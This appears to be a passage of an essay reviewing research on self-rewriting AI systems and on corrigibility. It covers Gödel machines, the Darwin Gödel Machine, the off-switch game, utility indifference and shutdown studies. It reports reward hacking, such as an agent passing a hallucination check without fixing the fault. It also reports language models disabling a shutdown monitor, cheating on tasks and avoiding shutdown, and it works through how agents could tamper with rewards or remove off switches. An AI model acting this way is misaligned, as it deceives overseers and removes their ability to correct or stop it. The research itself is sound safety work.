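To let through only one unsafe change in a million, the classifier has to set its threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the centre of the unsafe curve. That is 3.75 above the centre of the safe curve, so only about 87 safe changes in a million pass. In symbols, the most a classifier can achieve over N steps with a budget B is

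U*(N, B) = N × Φ( Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ )

where Δ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations from its centre. As the run gets longer, the threshold has to get stricter, so the classifier's total grows much more slowly than the verifier's.

| Steps | Classifier, at most | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
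| 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), measured the distance between the curves for three simulated robots and found values between 0.059 and 0.091. At a distance of 0.09, the same formula gives a classifier less than 2 units in a million steps.

The verifier's figure of 500,000 comes from multiplying a million steps by an assumed acceptance rate of one half, so it is less impressive than it looks. Scrivens's verifier starts from a controller known to be safe with a margin m, such as the distance by which a robot clears the nearest obstacle. If changing the parameters by one unit can shift the robot's path by at most L, any change smaller than m/L is safe. In one test, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the verifier accepted changes smaller than 0.0073.

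The acceptance rate therefore depends on the size of the proposed changes. Scrivens reports that the verifier accepts about half of random changes with a standard deviation of 0.00033 per parameter. At 0.01, the size he used to test the classifiers on the same robot, he reports that it accepts fewer than one in a million, so its total for a million steps would be below 1. In a run with the smaller changes, it accepted all 500 proposals and none was unsafe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well.

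The verifier can approve changes farther from the original controller by working in stages. After a series of small changes, it checks the new controller with the oracle, calculates a new safe distance and continues. This improved a simulated robot arm in ten stages without an unsafe change. When Scrivens added obstacles, however, the verifier let through unsafe changes in one run in five, six of them in 400 checks. For these runs he had estimated L from samples, and an estimate that is too low has the same effect as a false axiom in a Gödel machine.

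SGM is somewhere between the two. It can run more test cases on each candidate, which moves the curves apart. A hundred times as many cases make the distance ten times as large, measured in standard deviations. But if each attempt can use only a fixed number of win-or-lose observations, Wu and colleagues prove that SGM will almost surely accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever. After the last change, the program stays as it is, even if better versions exist. Their proof gives no useful estimate of when that will happen.

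### What every gate takes as given

Suppose the designers of the letter sorter install SGM but make r measure speed instead of correct delivery. Somebody then proposes the careful routine the designers wanted. Because it is slower, accepting it would be a false commitment, and SGM has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever making one. Cutting that budget to 1 per cent for safety makes the machine even less likely to accept the repair. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SGM "cannot repair a misspecified objective".

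The other two results also take the standard of improvement as given. Moser and colleagues' theorem concerns a gate that is given an exact definition of improvement and has to detect it. Scrivens assumes that the oracle is right about safety, so his two gates differ only in how reliably they reproduce its judgment.

One of Scrivens's experiments shows how much depends on the oracle. He used the verifier while fine-tuning a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, and whenever the model reached the edge of the safe region, an oracle tested it with ten hostile prompts. The model passed all 42 tests. In a second run, with fifty prompts per test, it failed 20 of 49. The verifier accepted a similar share of steps without consulting the oracle in both runs, 79 per cent in the first and 75.5 per cent in the second. Scrivens concludes that the experiment validates the mechanism but not the oracle.

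A criterion can also be wrong because it is shortsighted. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, illustrate how a rewrite can raise performance and still damage an agent's ability to learn. Their agent rewrites itself whenever it can prove an immediate gain in utility. It uses a polynomial to separate two kinds of points on a line, and it may raise the polynomial's degree to fit its data better. Each increase can be a real gain by the agent's own measure. Without a limit on the degree, the polynomial can eventually fit any labels, even random ones, and a good fit is no longer evidence that it will classify new points correctly. Wang and colleagues prevent this with a second condition that limits how flexible the model may become. The designers, rather than the agent, had to recognize that future learning mattered and write this condition into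 the gate.

Better gates reduce accidental drift, but they don't correct a wrong goal. SGM makes it unlikely that a series of changes will pass by luck, and a sound verifier rules it out. Engineers can still replace SGM's scoring rule without the gate's approval, but they then have to show that the new test is valid and account for its risk separately.

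## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a benchmark in place of a proof

Unlike a statistical gate, which allows errors but limits how often they may occur, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) has no limit on its error rate. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rewrites its own code and tests each new version on programming tasks. The program keeps even versions that score worse than the old one, in case their descendants do better.

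The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proof requirement because, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system is beneficial. The paper's example is a programming agent that gets a new tool for running tests. Even a tool that seems sure to help may confuse one language model while suiting another. Better theorem provers wouldn't solve this, because a proof would need axioms we don't have about what a particular language model writes when given a new tool, and the practical way to find that out is to run the model.

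### How the system works

Each agent consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which contains the prompts and tools and sets the order of the steps. The model is frozen, so the agent can edit only the code. In the main experiment the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The initial agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files.

An outer program, which the agents can't edit, runs 80 rounds:

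1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another language model reads the parent's log of a failed task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The outer program tests this child on ten tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets fifty more, and the best agents get another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

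No step requires the child to beat its parent. Scores matter when the outer program picks parents. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30 per cent and has no children has a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. Every agent without a perfect score has some chance of being chosen.

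Only 51.3 per cent of the child agents in the main experiment could still edit code. That failure rate at every rewrite would be too high for a machine that runs only once and cannot be reset. DGM can tolerate it because each parent changes a copy of itself inside a sandbox, and the outer program can test every version on the same tasks from the same starting point.

### What it gained, and at what cost

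Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the benchmarks SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Initial agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
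| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The best agents could view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task before choosing among them. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A gate that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both, and their descendants, including the best agent, would not have been produced.

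Some of the gain is probably luck, because the Polyglot scores in the table come from fifty tasks that also guided the search. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7 per cent of tasks, more than double the initial agent's 14.2 per cent but well below the 38 per cent in the table. The SWE-bench scores also come from tasks that guided the search.

The runs being compared didn't cost the same either. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. More money might have narrowed the gap, although the version without self-improvement, in which the initial agent makes every change, levelled off early. The case for the archive is also weaker outside this set-up. The version that always chooses the highest scorer imitates another system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which rose from 17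 to 53 per cent on its own random selection of SWE-bench tasks, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

The improvements carried over to other language models, but unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the code evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the initial code. The code evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

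### A perfect score for an uncured fault

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also gave DGM a different goal. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and made up the results. The researchers scored each agent on how well it avoided this, with a maximum score of 2.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes, but it did so by getting around the check, and the fault remained. The researchers noticed this and traced it to a recorded change in the agent's code. The outer program could not detect the exploit, since by its criterion this was the best agent in the archive. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such exploits were more frequent when the code was visible.

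In the main experiment, the model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so an agent could in principle have stored the answers. Here too, the researchers looked through logs and code changes by hand, and they found no sign of this.

### What people can replace and restore

A Gödel machine's utility function is part of the program that the machine rewrites, whereas DGM's score is outside the code that its agents rewrite. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, with agent code and the archive open to change while model calls and evaluation feedback come from outside. People can therefore replace the benchmark without first supplying a proof, as the researchers did when they switched from scoring programming to scoring invented tool results.

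The archive gives people a second way to correct the system. Suppose the postal company evolves letter sorters and scores them by speed. A fast, careless sorter scores 0.9 and a careful one 0.1. If they have equally many children, the careless sorter is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to be the next parent. The careful sorter will have few descendants, but its code stays in the archive. When the engineers learn that letters are going astray, they can rescore the whole archive by correct deliveries and continue from the careful sorter. A Gödel machine may have overwritten that code by then.

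Somebody still has to notice the fault, because an agent that exploits the score looks like an improvement. Going back to an earlier agent can't undo anything done outside the sandbox, and it would probably lead to the same fault again unless people also change the score. Until people step in, the score determines which agents have many descendants, so a wrong score favours the wrong lineages, just as a misspecified utility function favours the wrong rewrites. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations if the benchmark omits safety.

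### An earlier machine that undid its own changes

Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, which reverses self-rewrites not followed by faster reward, goes back to earlier code automatically. As Schmidhuber explains in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, it can undo a change from any point in the agent's life. The agent keeps a stack of checkpoints v₁, v₂ and so on, with its self-rewrites in between. Schmidhuber (2017) writes the condition at time t as

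R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v₁)]/(t − v₁) < [R(t) − R(v₂)]/(t − v₂) < …

where R(t) is the total reward up to time t. Average reward since each checkpoint must be higher than since the one before.

Suppose an agent has earned a total reward of 300 by step 1,000. It had earned 80 by its first checkpoint, at step 400, and 230 by its second, at step 800. Its average reward per step is 0.30 over its whole life, 0.37 since step 400 and 0.35 since step 800. Because the average since step 800 is lower than the average since step 400, the agent undoes the changes it made after step 800. It keeps the changes it made between steps 400 and 800 for now, but a later review can still remove them. In a task with two agents, two doors and two keys, self-rewrites under this rule cut the time per trial from 300,000 steps to 5,000.

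The success-story algorithm removes a bad change from its only program, while DGM leaves it in the archive and usually picks another parent. The success-story algorithm also accounts for more of a change's consequences, because the reward after a change depends on all the later changes it made possible. However, it can't separate a change's effects from coincidence. For example, if the post gets busier every December, whatever a letter sorter changed in November will look like a success.

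### Judging an agent by its descendants

DGM scores each agent only on its own work, but an agent's own success rate is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*). The Huxley-Gödel Machine, introduced in a paper Schmidhuber co-authored, therefore pools the successes and failures of an agent and all its descendants. If agent A solves 25 of 50 tasks and its descendants solve 60 of 200, its pooled rate is 85/250 = 0.34. If agent B solves only 20 of 50 but its descendants solve 120 of 200, its pooled rate is 140/250 = 0.56, so B is the better parent by this measure.

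This partly restores the approach of the target theorem, which also values a rewrite by everything that follows it. Another theorem states that, for a fixed criterion, knowing this long-run value exactly would be enough to implement a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate it from the descendants it has produced so far.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead changes how agents write child agents. Before it edits its code, an agent can compare its runs on several tasks, or its run with another agent's on the same task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists scores of 56.7 per cent for the Huxley machine and 78.3 per cent for the Mendel machine on sixty SWE-bench tasks, but the two machines used different language models, so the gap is weak evidence about the methods. Both machines still search for agents that score well on the benchmark.

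### Letting agents edit how they improve

In DGM's step 2, another model proposes an improvement by following instructions that people wrote and the agents can't change. *Gödel Agent* (2024) describes an earlier system with no such fixed step. The program rewrites its own code in memory as it runs, then evaluates whether its logic has improved and decides whether to continue. Part of the assessment therefore seems to be inside the program being assessed, as with the letter sorter that could delete its own recount.

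*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends DGM so that agents can rewrite the procedure that proposes and makes changes. On one of the test tasks, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71, though the initial agent scored 0 only because it didn't answer in the required format. The original DGM stayed at 0. A version of DGM that people had adapted to the task reached 0.59, which was not significantly different from 0.71.

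A further test gives better evidence that the agents had improved their own improvement procedure. The researchers moved evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The score rose by 0.62 in fifty rounds with only the evolved improvement procedure, compared with 0.10 with only the evolved task-solving code. The agents' additions to their own code included a performance tracker and a memory of what had worked.

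Agents could not change the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds. In a side experiment, they could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. These agents averaged 0.49 across two tasks, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the rule that people had written, but none of these differences was significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed partly to prevent agents from gaming it. They found that progress stopped within a few hundred rounds, and suggested that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be why. There is therefore a practical incentive to let agents change the evaluator too.

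### Letting the evaluator change

The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps evaluators, such as code reviewers and proof graders, in its archive alongside the agents whose work they judge. The search runs in periods. During each one, a single frozen evaluator scores every agent while rival evaluators develop in parallel. At the end of the period, the system compares all the evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human accept-or-reject decisions. If a rival does better than the current evaluator, it replaces it, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old one, because mixing scores from two criteria would mislead the search.

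On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the resulting agent solved 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks using GPT-6 Astra at low effort. A search with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra in a simple agent reached 68.8 per cent. At high effort, the evolved agent's lead over the simple one shrank to 2.7 points (85.7 against 83.0 per cent).

| System | Can agents edit how they improve? | Can they edit the choice of parents? | Can the evaluator change? |
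|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Partly: their own code, but not the step that proposes changes | No | No |
| Hyperagents | Yes | In a side experiment | No |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Yes | No | Yes, if the new one does better on fixed examples |

A Gödel machine judges a new utility function by the old one, so it rejects the repair of a misspecified goal. In the Red Queen machine, the old evaluator plays no part in choosing its replacement. The system's own search can therefore replace a bad evaluator if the fixed examples expose its fault. If they don't, the criterion for choosing evaluators has the same fault, and the system cannot correct it.

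In the experiments on reviewing papers, for example, a reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues added an objective that rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates. This reviewer was less accurate on the human decisions than the lenient one, but the system adopted it because the researchers had changed the criterion.

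## Can a fixed utility function be written to accept correction?

Researchers corrected the Red Queen machine by changing its criterion from outside. Designers could instead try to write a utility function that allows correction. The formula would never change, but its value would depend on what people later say, so they could redirect the machine without getting a new formula through its proof gate. This is the strongest reply to the claim that the first utility function is permanent. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* proved that realistic agents keep their goals, but calls that little consolation if the original function is bad. It recommends work on functions that learn what people value.

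If designers want a letter sorter to pursue whatever its engineers want, they must also write a rule for finding out what that is. Researchers have tried several such rules.

### Reward that people control

Schmidhuber's formula already allows some correction. His machine adds up rewards that it receives as inputs, and the formula doesn't specify what earns them. Suppose the postal company gives a reward of 3 for every letter sorted, and later gives it only for every letter that reaches the right address. The utility function hasn't changed, but the best way to maximise it is now to sort carefully. The machine needs only evidence of the new reward rule and axioms that allow for such a change.

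However, the function counts only the payments, not the company's reasons for making them. If the machine expects to earn 100 an hour under the old rule and 60 under the new one, it gains 40 an hour by preventing the change, perhaps by hiding the misdelivered letters. It could gain even more by taking over the payments. Schmidhuber's sample axiom that only external inputs can change the reward bits doesn't prevent this, because the machine can act on whatever sends those inputs.

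*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes this problem in an impossibility result. The agent has an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. If the sorter can get at most 3 a step honestly and 7 a step after tampering, and its discount factor is 0.9, honest work is worth at most 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Spending one step on tampering is worth 0.9 × 7/(1 − 0.9) = 63. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can make an agent fully *corrigible* in every environment of this kind. A corrigible agent accepts or assists attempts to correct it. The result assumes that tampering is possible and yields much more reward than honest work, so it doesn't apply to an agent that cannot reach its reward channel.

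Hibbard avoids the problem by calculating utility from a learned model of the world instead of directly from the inputs. A sorter that values delivered letters in its model gains nothing from false payment signals. But its designers must describe a delivered letter in advance, in terms the machine can match to whatever model it later learns. The company can no longer correct the goal by changing what it pays for, and a mistake in the description is as hard to repair as "letters per hour" was.

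### Learning what people value

A machine can also treat what people do as evidence about its goal. The agent that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, with its several candidate utility functions Uᵢ, scores a history h by

U*(h) = Σ P(Uᵢ given h) × Uᵢ(h)

Suppose one candidate utility function rewards speed and the other rewards correct delivery. The sorter's fast routine scores 100 for speed and 10 for delivery, and a careful routine scores 60 and 80. If the speed candidate has a probability of 0.8, the fast routine is worth 82 and the careful one 64. Complaints then arrive and lower that probability to 0.3. The fast routine is now worth 37 and the careful one 74, so the sorter switches. This correction happens within the fixed utility function, whereas the machine that counted letters per hour would have kept the fast routine.

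As Hibbard pointed out, though, U* itself never changes, and that includes P(Uᵢ given h), the rule that converts complaints into probabilities.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine of this type would let people switch it off. In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to permit the action or switch the robot off.

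For example, the sorter might consider dropping its address check. It believes this would be worth 10 to the company with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Being switched off is worth 0.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) | 2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Wait for engineers who always decide correctly | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |

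Waiting is worth 6 more than acting because the sorter learns from the engineers' decision which case it is in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the human decides rationally, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Real engineers make mistakes. If they decide wrongly a tenth of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 6 = 6.6, which is still better than the 2 from acting at once. The sorter would wait unless they were wrong more than 43 per cent of the time. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that dropping the check is good, however, acting at once is worth 9.6, and an error rate of 3 per cent is enough to make waiting worth less. If it were certain, any error rate above zero would be enough.

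This can be the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues object in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that the original paper calculated the robot's best action only under unrealistic assumptions, such as normally distributed beliefs. The sorter example shows the same trade-off between the machine's confidence and the engineers' reliability without those assumptions.

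More seriously, the machine may be confident and wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied robots whose programmers had made a mistake in the formula for what people value. In one game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and advises the robot. One robot in ten has a sign error and uses 2 + 52θ instead.

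A faulty robot still treats the advice as evidence about θ. But its formula values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no advice can change its choice. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the robot ignores that instruction for the same reason. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the human's average payoff across all games by 2.5. The other 95 per cent can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the average payoff is negative whatever the human does.

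The faulty robot is uncertain about the human's goal and keeps learning from the human, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends. But it can't learn that its formula has the wrong sign, because it uses that formula to interpret everything the human tells it. Carey notes that a wrong prior can do the same damage. If the sorter's prior leaves out the possibility that dropping the address check is harmful, no complaint can add it, just as no observation can add a missing environment to M.

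Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem is valid, but it applies only if the machine's beliefs about human values are correct. Carey replies that an off switch is for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it should depend on as little as possible, ideally one small module that engineers have verified. In the same game, a robot with a hard-coded shutdown response gives the human an expected payoff of 0.9. The losses return if the robot can find a route that avoids the place where the button works.

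### Compensating the machine for being shut down

*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, sets out what an agent would have to do to accept correction. Among other things, it should shut down when somebody presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and build only successors that also obey. One way to attempt this is *utility indifference*, an idea from Stuart Armstrong. If somebody presses the button, the utility function adds the utility the machine would have expected from carrying on. A sorter that expects 100 from further work and 0 from being off gets 100 in compensation, so it has no reason to resist the button or to press it.

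Too much compensation, such as 150, would make the sorter try to get itself shut down. Even the exact amount can fail, because in the simple version that Carey analyses, the machine gets the compensation only if the button still works. If removing the button lowers its total by 1, the sorter would end up with 99, so it leaves the button alone. But it removes the button if it can use the parts for something worth 1, because it would then end up with 101.

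A Gödel machine makes this worse. Deleting the code that checks for the button would probably save a little memory and running time, and the proof that 101 > 100 could be short. The relaxed machine, which accepts any change that does no harm, could delete the code even if that saved nothing.

Designers could compensate the machine for these gains as well, so that it is always indifferent. Carey points out that its choice is then often undefined. If people settle every tie, they must decide every action that affects the chance of a shutdown, which leaves the machine little autonomy. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares's group found that designers can at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

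The function must also define the button. Suppose the sorter's code identifies the button with one wire, and the engineers later install a better button on another wire. The machine gets no compensation when they press the new button, so it has a reason to resist. A rewrite that added the second wire to the definition would score lower under the current function, so the gate would reject it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that resistance to shutdown is as general as such results suggest. He examines Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it would get with its shutdown button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. One condition is that the agent cares only about the outcome and not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that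 some natural replies reject this condition. He adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and that staying switched on may not serve them all. He is right that designers can write a function that takes tampering into account, but they then have to define tampering.

### Proving that people can still correct the successor

Designers could also make the gate reject any rewrite without a proof that the operators can still stop and change the successor. Two recent designs offer definitions that such a proof could use.

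Nayebi's utility function is a weighted sum of five terms. From heaviest to lightest, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The gaps between the weights prevent the task from outweighing safety. Suppose the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. Acting without approval changes the first term from +1 to −1, which lowers its weighted value by 200. By Nayebi's bound, the agent can gain at most 190 from the other terms, so it waits.

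Nayebi proves that, for a single round, an agent following the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. Over many rounds, every program that the agent creates must inherit the five terms. Another theorem limits the probability of a violation when the agent has learned the terms imperfectly, but in the July 2025 version its conditions can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, which makes the agent almost indifferent to the future. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.1, it is about 1.1 billion times as large for ten rounds as for one. Tětek and colleagues found the same kind of growth in agents that optimise imperfectly.

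Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and a sorter that needed approval for every letter would certainly perform much worse. Nayebi proves that even a perfectly corrigible agent can do harm on average, for example if the people who approve its actions choose badly. No program can decide for every possible agent whether it will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. A proof gate would therefore reject some corrigible successors, just as it rejects some improvements.

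Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, has a way to turn nearly any goal into one that accepts updates, without asking for approval at every step:

1. The agent may refuse any update at no cost.
2. For each action, it estimates what the original goal would earn if it refused all updates.
3. Its new reward for the action is that estimate, whether or not it really refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting.
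4. It receives this reward when it chooses the action, before anything happens, and it ignores all later rewards.

In Hudson's example, a robot on a grid has to cross a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request before it can reach its target. A detour leads to a button that disables the tile. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, taking the detour lowers this to 8, and the tile sends a request half the time.

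| Choice | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Take the detour, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Take the detour, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses to shut down, or takes the detour if it cannot refuse. Under the new goal, it goes directly to the target and accepts any request. It also gains nothing by tampering with the reward channel, because the reward has already arrived by the time the action takes effect. Hudson proves that, if outcomes depend only on the agent's actions, the new goal performs as well as the original until the first update.

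Hudson also tested the idea on three language models. The models got coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. With the new goal in the prompt, this fell to 1 per cent. They still cheated on 92 per cent of the tasks, so the new goal kept them open to correction but did not remove the need for it.

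Some of the earlier defects remain. If the robot could earn more by selling the disabled tile's parts than it would lose by taking the detour, it would take the detour. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block updates as a side effect of something else. To cover successors, the method penalises actions that create incorrigible agents, but it assumes somebody has already identified those actions.

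The method also protects only updates sent through *designated channels*. One of Hudson's grid tests includes a second shutdown tile that isn't a designated channel, and the intended behaviour is to disable it. This makes sense if the second tile represents sabotage. But if the designers designate the wrong channel by mistake, the machine will disable the one they meant to use.

### How much has to be right at the start

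These designs show that a machine with a fixed utility function can come to pursue a better goal, but the rule that determines which human signals count and what they mean stays fixed. For example, the sorter might take its instructions from the chief engineer's email account. She retires, and the account passes to the marketing department, which wants speed. A successor program that obeyed the new chief engineer would follow the instructions from that account less well, so the gate rejects it. The error is in the rule for reading instructions, which the machine also uses to assess the repair.

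Still, the engineers have to get far less right than before. Hudson's definition lets an update replace any goal with any other, so an update should also be able to change the list of channels. If four of the sorter's five channels are faulty, the engineers can use the fifth to repair them. No message would have changed the sorter that counted letters per hour. Only errors that close or distort every channel remain beyond repair.

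### Christiano's argument that a partly corrigible agent improves

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that designers may not even need to get this much exactly right. He reasoned that an agent that mostly wants to help its operators will realise that they would want to know about its faults, so it will report them, avoid misleading anyone and help to build a successor with fewer faults. That successor will be better at all of this, so many imperfect starting points would lead to much the same good result. Christiano calls this range of starting points a broad *basin of attraction*.

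A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a sorter has 20 faults, and in each generation it helps its engineers remove half of them, but the work introduces one new fault. The number falls to 11, then 6.5, and is below 3 after five generations. A sorter that starts with 100 faults falls below 3 only two generations later. Both numbers approach 2, so the starting number has little effect in the long run, but the process never removes every fault.

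The model assumes that the sorter reports its faults, but a Gödel machine that counts letters per hour has no reason to report them. Christiano's agent must already give some weight to what its operators want, and this machine gives it none. His agent also judges a successor by whether the operators would approve of it, whereas the target theorem uses the machine's present utility function. Finally, his agent can act on a suspicion that it is mistaken, which a Gödel machine can do only if its axioms connect the suspicion to expected utility. A Gödel machine with one of the correctable functions would meet some of these conditions, and Christiano's argument would apply to it to that extent.

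Even Christiano's agent would leave some faults uncorrected. Suppose the sorter is trying to help but reads complaints in Welsh as praise. It would conclude that its Welsh customers are happy. It would also keep any fault that its operators mistakenly like. For example, if nobody complains about lost letters, the company may be pleased with the sorter's speed and ask it to go faster.

But somebody can report the Welsh fault in English. A fault escapes repair only if it distorts every report about itself, as the sign error does in Carey's game, and many ordinary mistakes don't do that. I expect the basin to be fairly wide for faults in how a machine does its work, and narrower for faults in how it understands people.

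Tests of language models give limited evidence. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials to finish a set of maths problems. An instruction to accept shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. For most of these models a clear correction was enough. But the tests involved only one task and no successors, so they can't show whether faults shrink from one generation to the next.

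### When a machine changes how it learns from people

All these replies assume that the machine stays able to learn from what people tell it, but a self-rewriting machine can change that ability too. In the off-switch example, correct advice is worth 6 to a sorter that is 80 per cent sure of its plan, but only 0.3 to one that is 99 per cent sure. If reading complaints uses computing time worth 0.5, the first sorter keeps its complaint reader and the second deletes it. If the second sorter's plan is wrong, it can then no longer learn this from complaints.

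Wang and colleagues showed that a useful rewrite can damage an agent's ability to learn, a conflict they call the *utility–learning tension*. They measure a model's flexibility by its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of examples that it can label in every possible way. A very flexible sorter could store 40 corrections as 40 exceptions and treat every other letter as before. They prove that a guarantee of learning that holds for any source of data survives self-modification if and only if the models the machine could reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension.

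Their gate limits flexibility and also requires a new model to beat the old one by a set margin on separate data. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least a fixed amount. If that amount is 2 percentage points, a machine with a current error rate of 30 per cent and a best possible rate of 10 per cent can make at most ten changes.

A very flexible model can still learn without the kind of guarantee the theorem gives. Large neural networks, for example, can fit random labels and yet often generalise well. Wang and colleagues' proof that a machine will destroy its own guarantee also assumes a utility function that rewards added flexibility. Their warning about the gate applies more widely. An agent that can edit the gate may have a reason to weaken it, so the gate must either stay fixed or accept only changes to itself that preserve the limit. They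 don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the gate.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* applies the same idea to human feedback. A system might lose the concepts it needs to understand a correction, give corrections less and less weight, or reject rewrites that would make it easier to correct. It could keep receiving feedback and running its update procedure while hardly changing. A small experiment compared a classifier trained up to a set limit with one trained beyond it. Their accuracy was similar (91.7 and 91.5 per cent), but the same corrections improved the first by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044. Both improvements varied by more than 0.003 between runs, so the experiment illustrates the argument but adds little support. The paper's proposed test is more useful. Engineers would give every new version a standard set of corrections and check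 whether its behaviour also changes in cases outside that set.

This kind of check must not depend on the rule that the system is revising. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, warn that if a system revises its evaluation criteria along with its method of improvement, higher scores may reflect only a change in what it measures. For example, a sorter's reported customer satisfaction could rise from 80 to 95 per cent because it had begun to count silence as satisfaction. Pu and colleagues therefore want to compare the old and new methods using the same resources and external criteria. The sorter's engineers could test each new complaint reader on the same file of complaints, whose meaning they had settled themselves.

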